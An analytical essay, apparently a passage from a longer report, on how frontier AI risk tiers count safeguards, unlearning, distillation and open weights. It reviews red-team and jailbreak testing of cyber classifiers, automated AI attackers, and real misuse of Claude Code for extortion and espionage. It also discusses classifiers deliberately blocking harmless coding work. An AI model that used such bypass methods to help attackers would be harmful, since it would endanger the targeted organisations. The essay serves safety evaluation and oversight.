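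### What a fixed tier leaves out

People who want safeguards to count can reply that a fixed tier describes the bare model, which ordinary customers will never use. A hospital choosing a coding assistant, or an official deciding who may buy it, would see the same label on a heavily guarded product as on the bare model. A fixed tier also gives developers no credit for safeguards, so a company that spends heavily on classifiers and monitoring may get the same High rating as one that spends nothing.

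The complaint about information is correct, but a label that counts safeguards also leaves out information, because it doesn't show how risky the model is without them. In the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*, which covers one of its models, Meta could not rule out high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards. With safeguards, it rated the residual risk "moderate or lower" in every area.

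Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) says that, for this later release, Meta could no longer rule out high risk in cybersecurity either. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the hacking exercises in the Cybench test, up from 65.4% for Muse Spark 1.0. The residual rating, which takes safeguards into account, was again "moderate or lower" in every area. Anyone who saw only that rating would have missed the jump in hacking ability, which Meta calls the defining change in dangerous capability for the release.

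Ratings after safeguards can also rest on fairly weak evidence. Meta's example of an acceptable result on a test of biological-weapons questions is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time, and at least 40% of the time under typical jailbreak attacks. By that standard, a model could give unsafe answers to up to 60% of those attacks and still pass. Meta also relies on other protections and may require better results from a more capable model, but a test result like this is a weak basis for lowering a tier.

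Whether developers get credit for safeguards depends on what the tier triggers. If High means "Do not release", a developer gains nothing from safeguards unless they can change the tier. If it means "Deploy with mitigations", safeguards allow the developer to sell the model, which surely matters more to it than a lower rating. OpenAI could sell Astra despite its Critical rating. The complaint that developers get no credit is much stronger when somebody outside the company, such as a government or a large buyer, treats every model in a tier alike.

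### Two entries instead of one

A laboratory can record both the capability tier of the model and the residual risk of each release after safeguards. It would use the tier to decide how well to protect the weights and whether a release needs safeguards. The residual risk would then help it decide whether a particular release can go ahead, and to whom.

OpenAI's 2023 scorecard was already close to this. Among current frameworks, Meta's comes closest, because Meta publishes both ratings for each area of risk, along with some of the tests behind them. The Muse Spark 1.1 report also shows two weaknesses in Meta's approach.

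"Before mitigation" can refer to more than one configuration. Meta tested the deployed system, a helpful-only variant, and an "unmitigated" version, which lacks the outer guardrails but apparently still has its trained refusals. Meta sensibly uses the helpful-only variant as an upper bound on tests where refusals might interfere, but readers have to check which configuration produced each number.

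The other problem is that the ratings before and after mitigation use the same words. Meta writes that Muse Spark 1.1 "operates within the 'moderate or lower risk' threshold", but under Meta's own framework a threshold is a rating before mitigation, and the model's rating before mitigation was high. A journalist or customer could easily quote the lower rating as the model's tier. Separate scales with different names would prevent this.

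Other developers assess capabilities and safeguards separately but don't publish a rating for each. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, most safety policies compare a model's test results with thresholds for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) still has separate sections on capabilities and safeguards. But OpenAI's framework has no scale for residual risk, and its Safety Advisory Group only has to decide whether the safeguards are sufficient.

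Google DeepMind (2025) also combines its capability levels with "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". Anthropic's two ratings of Fable 5 for chemical and biological weapons amount to two entries. The method cannot be used for cyber, the area where Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ most, because there is no cyber tier to put in the first entry.

When a model has a public version and a restricted version with fewer safeguards, each needs its own residual rating. Meta gave Muse Spark 1.1 one rating for both its own app and the interface for outside developers, treating the interface as the worst case. That works while both have similar protections. But if a company has deliberately removed the cyber safeguards from one version, a single worst-case rating would make the public version look as risky as the restricted one, and an average would be meaningless. Each rating would also need a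 date, because a new jailbreak can make it wrong overnight.

### When a rival releases an unguarded model

Under section 4.3 of its 2025 framework, on "marginal risk", OpenAI may require weaker safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. If a rival puts a model online with no safeguards, and it is as good at cyberattacks as OpenAI's, an attacker whom OpenAI blocks can switch to the rival's model. OpenAI's strictest filters then prevent very few attacks but still get in the way of legitimate users.

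OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the rival's release has happened. It may then adjust its requirements in that area of risk if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to show that they are.

OpenAI added the last condition to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety", but it only slows the race. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of attacks and a rival blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 55% and still be more protective. If another rival then appeared that blocked only 20%, OpenAI could drop again. Each step might look harmless because attackers would already have had a less protected model to use, but the least careful company would end up setting the standard for everyone. The main limit on this decline is the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI itself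 judges whether it meets that condition.

The rival's model doesn't have to be in the same tier as OpenAI's. The clause covers any High or Critical system, so only the condition on overall risk stops OpenAI from citing a rival's High model to loosen the safeguards on its own Critical one.

Even without the clause, the Safety Advisory Group considers other companies' releases, and any public evidence of their safeguards, when it judges whether OpenAI's own safeguards are sufficient. The line between such a judgment and an adjustment that OpenAI must announce is unclear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* nevertheless supports the clause. It doubts that OpenAI would stay more protective than its rivals, but prefers a promise of public notice to OpenAI weakening its safeguards without announcing it. It also suggests that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards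 are inadequate.

OpenAI sets the tier by capability, so if it weakened the protection of a Critical model, the model would still be recorded as Critical and the change would at least be visible. If OpenAI instead based the tier on how much risk a release adds to the world, a rival's release could lower the tier itself, and perhaps weaken the protection of the weights too. Meta guards against this in its cyber scenarios by comparing costs with what attackers could manage without any frontier AI, so a rival's model doesn't change the baseline.

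### One model in two versions

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with High cyber capability, sells a safeguarded version to the public, and gives 200 vetted organizations a version without the cyber safeguards.

| How the laboratory sets the tier | Guarded version | Restricted version |
|---|---|---|
| After safeguards, as OpenAI did in 2023 | Medium, if the safeguards hold up in tests | High, unless the laboratory counts vetting as a safeguard |
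| By capability, as OpenAI has done since 2025 | High; release depends on refusals, classifiers and monitoring | High; release depends mostly on trust in the users |
| Two entries, close to Meta in 2026 | High capability; low residual risk while the safeguards hold | High capability; low residual risk while only trustworthy users have access |

The 2023 method works least well for the restricted version. That version answers the test questions freely, so it scores high, and the laboratory cannot release it. OpenAI did say that limiting release to trusted parties might be enough to lower a model to medium. If the laboratory accepts this, both versions are rated medium, and the rating doesn't show their only difference, which is that one will write an attack on request and the other is supposed to refuse.

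Suppose someone publishes a universal jailbreak for the guarded version. Under the 2023 method, its tier should rise to high at once, but the old label remains until someone reruns the tests. If capability sets the tier, the label was already High, and the laboratory has to repair the safeguards or withdraw the product. With two entries, the laboratory also has to raise the residual risk listed for the guarded version. The entry for the restricted version can stay the same because its users never needed a jailbreak.

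## Which kinds of safer version change what the model can do

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in the safeguards around them. A lab can also make a safer version by changing the weights, through refusal training or an attempt to remove a dangerous skill, or by building a weaker model. Whether such a version belongs in a lower capability tier depends on whether its weights still contain the dangerous ability and, if so, who could restore it.

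### An outer layer: how Fable 5 works

According to Anthropic's June system card, Fable 5 screens requests in two stages. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a conversation. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. If it blocks a conversation in the apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts through tools, because these make widespread abuse possible.

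After Fable 5 returned to the market, Anthropic set out four categories of request that the cyber classifiers distinguish. One is prohibited uses, which help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid and hiding an intrusion from security software. Fable 5 is supposed to block all of these.

High-risk dual use includes much of the daily work of penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems. Like criminals, they write exploits and move from one compromised machine to the next, but they have the company's permission. Anthropic doesn't yet have good enough ways to check who is asking and whether they have permission, so Fable 5 blocks these requests too.

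Low-risk dual-use requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, tend to be defensive. Fable 5 allows many of them but still blocks a large fraction. Benign requests, such as debugging, installing patches and reverse-engineering malware, should get through.

Searching for flaws is low-risk dual use if widely available models can find them, and high-risk dual use if they can't. The boundary therefore moves when rival models catch up. Anthropic has also moved it by choice. Starting with Claude Opus 5 in July, it let all users search source code for flaws but kept blocking searches of compiled programs, which are more common in attacks.

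Fable 5 also blocks some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers have a "safety margin", so a request has to look clearly safe to get through. With a wider margin, the classifiers miss fewer dangerous requests, and someone who finds a minor jailbreak often gets only a harmless answer. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than in any earlier launch, knowing that this would frustrate users. In June it added a classifier to counter one reported bypass, and that classifier flags even more routine coding and debugging. In September, Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 but reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch.

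Fable 5 is in effect a mixture of two models, because Opus 4.8 handles the blocked areas. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives no uplift over Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, and publishes no separate cyber scores for it. That conclusion applies to the product rather than the underlying model, and holds only as long as the classifiers work.

The weights are much more capable. Anthropic reports that in a test on known Firefox flaws, with some of the browser's defenses missing, Mythos 5 built a full exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. All of that ability is in Fable 5's weights, so Anthropic could bring it back, as could someone who stole the weights or a user with a good enough jailbreak.

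Anthropic's own cyber rating also depends on the model's weights rather than its safeguards. The company's separate compliance framework has two cyber tiers, and Anthropic places Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still need human input to complete large operations. It tested Mythos 5 with the safeguards off, so the result applies equally to the model Fable 5 is built on. It then chose to add the classifiers because the scores were so high.

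### Trained refusals

Refusal training, unlike a classifier, changes the model's weights, but it mainly affects whether the model will help and leaves most of its knowledge and skill in place. Laboratories rely on this when they test helpful-only versions of their own models. Anthropic used one in its trials on chemical and biological weapons, and experts found that it gave substantial help. It still showed some tendency to refuse or underperform on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions.

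A user can get past refusals with a jailbreak, and anyone who can train the model further may be able to remove them. If the model stays in the company's data center, the only people who can train it are the company, anyone who steals a copy of it, and customers whom the company allows to fine-tune it (train it further on chosen examples).

Refusals have one advantage over classifiers in that they remain when somebody copies the weights. They may stop a careless user of a stolen copy, but they won't stop a capable attacker for long. Refusals therefore lower the residual risk of a release but don't justify lowering the capability tier.

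### Removing the ability

A developer can also try to make a model incapable of a dangerous task. The developer can filter certain material out of the training data, or use unlearning, which is further training meant to make a finished model lose particular knowledge. A third method is to keep one skill weak during training while the others improve.

Anthropic said in its April 2026 launch announcement for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It didn't explain how, or how much difference this made. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, read the model's system card as showing cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, although the new model was more capable overall.

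That pattern could mean that the effort partly worked, or that this upgrade just didn't help much with hacking. To find out which, Anthropic would need to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained without the suppression. It doesn't seem to have relied on the suppression, because it released the model with classifiers that block high-risk cyber requests.

Opus 5's results suggest that cyber skill is hard to keep out of a good programming model. Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cyber tasks, yet the model built a full exploit in 52.4% of the Firefox attempts, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8. Anthropic thinks the gain probably came from general improvement, which is plausible because a model that is better at understanding large programs will also be better at seeing how they break. Removing the skill might therefore also remove some of the coding ability that customers pay for. Detailed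 knowledge of dangerous pathogens is probably easier to remove without losing abilities that most customers want.

Unlearning may not remove information from a model. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) tested whether further training could bring back facts that a model was supposed to have lost, including facts missing from the new training material. This training restored 88% of the model's original accuracy, so most of the information must still have been in the weights, and unlearning had only made it harder to reach.

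Filtering the training data works better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text relevant to biological threats before training fairly small models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of later training on such text, over ten times more than models protected by earlier methods, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the conversation. A filtered model with a search engine may therefore regain part of what the developer left out.

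There is a good case for placing a model in a lower tier if it can't do the dangerous task, but the developer needs stronger evidence of this than a low score on the usual tests. A model whose ability is only suppressed can score as low as one that lacks it, so testers should give the model search tools and try to retrain the ability into it.

### Smaller and distilled siblings

Many developers sell a cheaper model alongside their best one, often made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation can also make unlearning more durable. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained fresh models on the outputs of models that had undergone unlearning. The new models picked up the behavior without most of the knowledge that unlearning had left hidden, and the removed ability was much harder to restore.

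A smaller model in the same family has its own weights, so it can have its own tier. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, it applied its stronger ASL-3 protections only to Opus 4. Anthropic describes Sonnet 4 as generally less capable. OpenAI likewise rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna below Astra after testing them separately.

It can be hard to say how much weaker a sibling model is, because the gap can vary by task. In Anthropic's test on open-source software, Opus 5 caused a crash or worse in 79.4% of its targets, against 80% for Mythos 5. But it achieved the most serious kind of exploit on only four targets, against 13 for Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, judged the two similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected company networks once inside. So Opus 5 is close to Mythos 5 if the tier depends on finding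 flaws or moving through a weak network, but well behind it if the tier depends on writing exploits. Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5.

Outsiders can distill a model too, without access to its weights. Fable 5 has a classifier against this, because Anthropic worries that someone could release the distilled model without suitable safeguards. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had built its open-weight model Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that some experts doubt his claim, including Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute, who noted that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks.

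A company that distilled Fable 5 would get little of its best hacking skill directly, because Opus 4.8 answers most of the cyber requests. But the company could collect Fable 5's answers to ordinary programming questions, and evidence from Opus 5 suggests that general coding ability comes with a good deal of cyber ability. The distilled model would need its own tests, and the company would decide whether to give it any safeguards.

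### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can run the model without its classifiers and train it further. The model still has its trained refusals at first, but further training can remove them. OpenAI therefore has its testers retrain such a model before rating it.

OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) tried to make the most dangerous versions they could. They trained gpt-oss on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browsing, and on hacking exercises in which it could write and run code. They then compared these versions with other open-weight models and with OpenAI's closed models.

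The retrained versions performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below High in both biology and cybersecurity. gpt-oss may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't advance the frontier by much. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI's researchers judged gpt-oss by the most dangerous version a user could plausibly make, which is the right version to judge when users will have the weights. They had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so their failure to reach High is fairly strong evidence that most attackers would fail too. But the result is only a lower bound on what the model can be made to do. If someone later gets more out of it, OpenAI can't recall the weights people have already downloaded, whereas it could add safeguards to a closed model.

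Publishing the weights also brings the entries for capability tier and residual risk close together. The developer has few safeguards left to count on, so the residual risk depends mostly on what a retrained version can do and on what other open models already offer.

### The inheritance rules laboratories have written down

OpenAI has a written test for when a model needs a new assessment. Under its framework, OpenAI must assess a new or changed deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and an existing Safeguards Report doesn't already cover the risks. Its examples include:

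- every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only OpenAI's staff use them
- significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding major features
- small updates and distilled models that turn out to be unexpectedly capable

The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases. A restricted version like Mythos 5 isn't on the list, but lifting the cyber safeguards for a group of customers would surely be a significant change in how the company offers the model. Because the weights are the same, the old Capabilities Report would still apply and the restricted version would keep the tier, but the company would need a new Safeguards Report to release it.

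In 2025 Anthropic required new tests of an updated version of one of its models if the update was "notably more capable", which meant a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective computing power, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and related methods had accumulated. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 met neither condition compared with Opus 4, but ran some automated tests anyway.

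Anthropic has since used a stronger model's test results as an upper limit on a weaker model's risk. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests for chemical and biological risk and skipped the trials with human participants. Experts had already tested the stronger Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered the chemical risk of Opus 4.8 "bounded by these prior findings".

This saves a lot of expensive testing, but it is safe only if the stronger model is better at everything that matters. Opus 4.8 scored higher than Mythos Preview on two of the published measures, including one part of a test on evading the screening of DNA orders (0.46 against 0.09). It was level or behind on the rest, so Anthropic's overall judgment is reasonable. But a limit based on average ability can miss a particular skill at which the weaker model is better.

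The gap was smaller still for Opus 5, which performed about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests and slightly better on some. Anthropic relied on other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger, and concluded that Opus 5 did not reach the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. But Anthropic had said the same conclusion was much less clear for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5, it may have carried the mistake over to Opus 5.

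Arguments of this kind work in two situations. If a stronger model is below a threshold, a weaker one should be below it too. OpenAI makes a similar assumption in its footnote on models that it distills, fine-tunes or compresses. If a weaker model has crossed a threshold, a stronger one has probably crossed it too. Anthropic used this reasoning to treat Opus 5 as able to help with known weapons, because it already treated the less capable Sonnet 4.6 that way.

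Neither argument determines the tier of a model that is weaker than one above the threshold. A small model distilled from Astra, which is Critical, might be Critical, High or neither. Meta's rule fills part of this gap by presuming that a model keeps its tier after a minor change that increases its capability. For a much smaller model, the developer has to run the tests.

### Which versions can earn a lower tier

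| Kind of version | Is the dangerous ability still in the weights? | Who could bring it back? | Is there a reason to lower the capability tier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer layer, as in Fable 5 | Yes | The developer, a thief, or a user with a jailbreak | No |
| Trained refusals | Yes, nearly all of it | The same people, and customers who can fine-tune the model | No |
| Unlearning or suppression | Often, in a form that is harder to reach | Anyone who can retrain the model | Only if determined retraining fails to restore it |
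| Filtered training data | Much less of it | Someone with the missing material and the means to train on it; a user who supplies the material may restore part of it | Yes, if tests with search tools and retraining confirm the loss |
| Smaller or distilled sibling | As much as its own tests show | Someone able to train it much further | Yes, if its own tests support a lower tier |
| Published weights | Yes, unless the developer removed it first | Anyone with enough skill and computing power | No; the developer should rate the worst version users could make |

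When unlearning hides a skill in a closed model, the developer can leave the model's tier unchanged until its own testers have tried to restore the skill by retraining and failed. In the meantime, it can count the unlearning as a reduction in residual risk, because a hidden skill is almost as good as gone if nobody outside the company can retrain the model. A developer might argue that this also justifies a lower tier, and that retraining tests are too strict for a closed model. But a lower tier would let the company relax the security that keeps outsiders from getting the weights and retraining the model themselves.

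## What tests show about safeguards against cyber misuse

Fable 5's weights have all of Mythos 5's hacking ability, so the public version's remaining risk depends on how well its safeguards work. They stop nearly all misuse when nobody tries to get around them. Skilled testers given a few days have had partial success in bypassing them, but it's much harder to say what they would achieve in a few months.

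### Openly harmful requests

In its simplest test, Anthropic gave Fable 5 the hacking tasks that normally measure a model's capability, with the classifiers switched on. Blocked requests failed instead of falling back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 made no progress on these tasks. On ExploitBench, the set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 could exploit more than half of the 41 flaws to run any code it chose.

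The flags came after 27 turns on average, in runs of up to 300. Much of the early work on an exploit is reading code and setting up tools, which looks like ordinary programming, so a late block probably still denies the attacker nearly everything of value. A shorter task might be finished by then, although a classifier would presumably detect an explicit request for ransomware much sooner.

Anthropic also measured what share of a set of harmful examples Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged, and the classifiers scored at the top of the scale. That is reassuring, but the test is now too easy to show whether the next version is better.

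OpenAI's comparable figures come from tests of how useful its models are to defenders. In its default setting, Astra completes 7.4% of red-teaming tasks, in which a user imitates an attacker to find weaknesses. With Daybreak Blue, the setting for verified defenders, it completes 76.9%. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 8% in its default setting, so the public version of Astra completes slightly fewer of these tasks even though the underlying model is far better at them.

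An unskilled or lazy attacker may well ask for an exploit outright, and these results suggest that the safeguards stop such requests. But the benchmark tasks are plainly offensive, and an attacker who has been blocked once has a reason to disguise the next request. Testers have to try to bypass the safeguards to find out whether they also stop disguised requests.

### Attacks by human testers

Anthropic expects its classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", and promises to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public. For its tests, it wrote offensive tasks such as exploiting a flaw, making ransomware and breaking into a target system. It chose tasks that two older models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of skill.

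The best-known result comes from a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic's launch announcement said the contest had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. The system card shows that testers spent those hours on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, though most readers of the announcement would assume they attacked Fable 5. The two models shared the same second-stage classifier, but Anthropic trained a separate first-stage probe for Opus 4.8 because the probe has to fit each model. In a smaller private contest, participants attacked Fable 5 itself and made 2,000 submissions, none of which was a successful jailbreak.

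The 1,000 hours are also an estimate, which Anthropic worked out from about 100,000 attempts. That is an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so most can't have been very elaborate. Contestants had to use a website instead of the programming interface, which ruled out heavily automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic lists these limits itself. Two attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks.

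If an event hasn't happened in n independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/n (a rule of thumb for 95% confidence). For zero successes in 2,000 submissions, that bound is 0.15%. But it applies only to further submissions of the same kind, from the same sort of people under the same restrictions. It provides very little evidence about a well-funded team that builds its own tools and works for months, because a failure to find a jailbreak is evidence only about attacks that take no more effort and skill than the search did.

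The UK AI Security Institute got further than the contestants in much less time. It tested the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and within a few hours its testers had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to take several malicious steps in a row using tools. They could not reliably get it to carry out a long attack from start to finish, but they were working on changes that might make this possible. Testing was still going on when Fable 5 went on sale.

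The institute warns against using the hours it reports to compare Fable 5 with other models, because the testing window was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. But the result shows that a skilled team could get individual answers about attacks in an afternoon. Such answers probably help an experienced hacker more than a beginner, who needs the model to do the whole job.

Another partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, also tested the launch version with single questions. It tried 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 answered none of the harmful requests. The institute's testers succeeded with the same kind of request, presumably because they developed their own attack. Blocking published jailbreaks helps against people who copy attacks from the internet, but it's weak evidence that the safeguards will block new ones.

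Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the institute found some way around the protections of every system it had tested over two years of work in cybersecurity and other sciences. The protections varied widely in quality, but the institute saw large improvements, including an increase in the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak.

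Anthropic also hired testing companies, among them Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, for both the June and the September releases.

| Tester | Model under attack | Effort | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private bounty, June | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
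| UK AI Security Institute, June | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions; some runs of malicious steps; no reliable complete attack |
| Trajectory Labs, June | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting an earlier jailbreak; about five days seeking a universal one | A working Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, June | Probably Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No success |
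| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon |

The June exploit for Firefox is the most serious outcome in the table. Experts took five days to adapt a method they had already developed against an earlier version of the safeguards, and it worked on a real offensive task. So the safeguards roughly met Anthropic's own standard of several days, with little margin. The testers' other jailbreaks didn't carry over from one task to the next, so an attacker would have to repeat most of the work for each new target.

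Trajectory Labs' September work is harder to interpret. The company reported 11 possible breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that one was repair work that its rules allow and that six others produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers obtained an exploit, but only because a second, less capable model supplied the critical parts.

Anthropic expects that less capable models would have produced comparable results without Fable 5.1. This may well be right, particularly as one of the targets was a famous flaw from 2021, but it has not been tested. Anthropic could easily check by giving the weaker model the same four tasks alone. If the weaker model failed, Fable 5.1 would have given the testers some real help even though its classifiers were working as designed.

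This testing continues after the launch. After Amazon reported a bypass of Fable 5 later in June, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. The program should bring in people with more varied skills than a handful of contractors, but it will miss any jailbreaks that people choose not to report.

### Attacks by other AI models

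Human testers are expensive and get tired, so Anthropic also built an automated attacker from a helpful-only version of Opus 4.7. The attacker has up to 400 turns to get the target model to complete a short hacking task. It can see when the safeguards have blocked it, and it can return to an earlier point and try something else, which the bounty contestants couldn't do.

In June, the attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the tasks (5.4% according to SC Media), compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7, both with their default safeguards. The success rate against Fable 5 was about a tenth of the rate against Opus 4.8. Part of this improvement may come from stricter rules rather than stronger classifiers, since Fable 5 is designed to block dual-use work, and the attacker needs no jailbreak for a task that Opus 4.8 allows.

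Most of the tasks were simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic therefore doesn't regard the remaining 5% as a significant weakness, and as of June it had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks in its production system. This is plausible, because a long attack gives the classifiers many more chances to detect it. However, the attacker was an older and weaker model than its target. A better attacker, or a human expert working with one, might well raise the 5% figure.

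Anthropic repeated the test in September with better isolation, seven new tasks in place of two old ones, and eight runs for each model. The new suite includes ransomware, large-scale data theft, known flaws in widely used software, and programs that copy themselves. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 on the new test. Because the tasks and grading had changed, September's results can't be fairly compared with June's 5%.

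Even with equally robust safeguards, the risk is slightly higher because the model behind them has improved. Mythos 5.1 built a full exploit in 98% of its attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4% for Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5.1 would therefore give an attacker a somewhat better tool. The new model is also slightly more willing than Opus 5 to accept claims of permission that it can't verify, so the safeguards rely more on the classifiers.

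Gray Swan, the company that ran the bounty with Anthropic, tested Fable 5.1 with its own automated attacker. This test is useful because Gray Swan wrote the tasks independently. It used 24 scenarios, each built around a code file with a known flaw. The attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to demonstrate them, both of which Anthropic allows, but it got no working exploit. It also asked the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

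### OpenAI's refusal figures

OpenAI's most prominent number is that Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests in its set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested the models without the classifiers that protect them in normal use, so the figure measures only trained refusals, which are one of several layers of protection. It does not measure how often an attacker would get past the whole system.

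The comparison also favors the newer model. OpenAI took the requests from AI attackers that it had instructed to defeat GPT models, and it deliberately made them hard for the earlier ones. A fair test of the newer model would use requests designed to defeat that model. OpenAI itself says that the older models' low scores are to be expected.

OpenAI drew half of the requests from an attacker that had played no part in Astra's training, to test whether Astra had merely learned to recognize familiar attacks. This is a good precaution, but the 91.5% combines the results from both halves. The improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol's 59% to Astra's 91.5% is far too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 53.9% to 64.1% for Sol and 88.4% to 94.4% for Astra. Astra's refusals have surely become harder to get around, but the gap probably exaggerates by how much.

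Cyber is still Astra's weakest area in this test. It refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of requests in the four sets about biology and violence. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the two cheaper models in the family, refused fewer of the cyber requests than Astra, at 79.8% and 87.5% respectively. A model that refused everything would score 100%, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when the request is legitimate.

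A refusal rate per request can also make a model seem safer than it is when an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. This is only an illustration, because real attempts aren't independent and repeated attempts may attract attention. OpenAI separately tests models against a persistent attacker that adapts to their answers over a series of attempts. A model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test.

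OpenAI red-teamed the complete system, including its classifiers. Neither the cyber jailbreaks from earlier testing nor systematic variations on known attacks led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench. But when OpenAI's automated attackers searched for new methods, they found further jailbreaks that got Astra to help with exploit development. OpenAI says it has put countermeasures in place and is still testing them.

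One part of this automated search used an estimated 200,000 hours on A100-class chips to run Astra, or about 23 years on a single chip, not counting the computing for the models attacking it. The attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. An outside attacker would probably have needed more effort to find the same jailbreaks. The search still found jailbreaks after several rounds of strengthening, and it showed that the older attacks were a poor guide to them.

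Four private companies also tested Astra's safeguards, and OpenAI says that none found a jailbreak that met its criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak must unlock work that the policies forbid, and OpenAI then checks how much of the model's skill remains. A jailbreak that worked for only one narrow task, or that left the model too impaired to write a good exploit, might not qualify. This is a sensible way to look for the most dangerous jailbreaks, but the result doesn't rule out jailbreaks that fell short of the criteria. OpenAI also doesn't say how many hours the companies spent testing, so the result is difficult to compare with Anthropic's.

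Most of the improvement OpenAI has measured in its safeguards is in refusals. In offline tests, the monitor that makes the final decision on blocking performs about as well for Astra as it did for GPT-5.5, two generations earlier. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can also switch Astra to a stricter setting, in which it refuses most of the dual-use work it would normally do.

### Attackers who used real products

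Red-team exercises simulate attacks, but AI laboratories also publish reports on real ones. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that an extortionist had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and had sometimes demanded ransoms of more than $500,000. That November, it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool against about 30 targets and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work in that campaign, though the model sometimes invented login details or overstated what it had found.

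Anthropic noticed the case it reported in November in mid-September and took about ten days to map the operation, banning accounts as it identified them. The monitoring eventually worked, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Whether monitoring is an adequate safeguard depends on how quickly it leads to a response. A few days may be quick enough to stop a long espionage campaign but much too slow to stop an attack that takes a few hours.

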